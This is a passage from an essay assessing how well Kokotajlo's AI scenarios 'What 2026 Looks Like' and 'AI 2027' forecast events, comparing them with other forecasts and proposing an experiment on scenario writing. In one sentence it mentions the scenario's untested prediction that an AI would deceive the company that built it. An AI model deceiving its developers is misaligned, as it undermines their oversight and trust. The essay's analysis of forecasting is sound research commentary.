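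A storyline also has no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for it. If Kokotajlo thought in 2021 that each of his 35 predictions had about a 55 percent chance of coming true, he should have expected to get about 19 fully right, as he did. If he was 95 percent sure of each, he was badly overconfident, but the story would read the same. In the interview with Collier, he says he never expected all of it to happen, because a complete story is certain to get many things wrong, but that still leaves a wide range of probabilities he could have had in mind.

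A raw percentage also doesn't account for how difficult the predictions were. The 2025 evaluation counts "the hype is building" as one prediction and the computing power of the largest training run as another. It does rate each prediction's difficulty, but the ratings again rely on one person's intuition, and they were made several years after the predictions, when it is easy to forget what once seemed unlikely.

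Comparing the scenario with other forecasts from the same time is more informative. In a survey about 2025, forecasters expected a score of 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The actual score was 81 percent, which *AI 2027* had also overestimated. The forecasters underestimated the revenue of AI companies by about a factor of two, while the scenario was nearly right. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of events and found that superforecasters, people with excellent records in geopolitics, had underestimated AI most. AI experts were closer but still expected progress to be too slow, and those who were too optimistic were mostly leaders of AI companies, who were only slightly off. *AI 2027* looks respectable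 by comparison, although its story was somewhat too fast for most of its first 16 months.

But this success doesn't show that the method works. People reread "What 2026 Looks Like" because its predictions turned out well, and nobody grades the forgotten AI stories of 2021. Kokotajlo may be good at forecasting AI with or without a story. Writing *AI 2027* in detail also didn't settle what its team believed about the dates, and their forecasts have moved a great deal since publication. Their timelines grew longer during 2025. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then reports that Kokotajlo's median for an AI that can replace a company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. By November, the whole team expected AI to replace human AI researchers at some point in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows it down.

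The most dramatic events in *AI 2027* also still lie ahead. Its good forecasts of revenue and coding in 2025 don't test its predictions about political turning points or about whether an AI would deceive the company that built it. Those predictions made the scenario famous, and they could be wrong even if every number up to April 2027 is right.

Kokotajlo gives reasons for writing stories that don't depend on the score. He told Collier that when he writes a possibility out in full, he sometimes finds that every step makes sense, and sometimes finds holes in the plot that he can't repair. Writing can also raise a question that nobody has asked. He only started to think about how chatbots would come to describe themselves and what they want when he reached that point in the story.

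To test whether scenario exercises improve judgement, a researcher could give a few hundred forecasters the same questions about AI over the next two years. Half of them, chosen at random, would first write a year-by-year story, while the others spent the same time on past trends. Comparing the two groups' Brier scores would show whether writing the story improved accuracy. Both groups should also list the questions they would want answered next, because the story writers might notice things the others missed even if their forecasts were no better.
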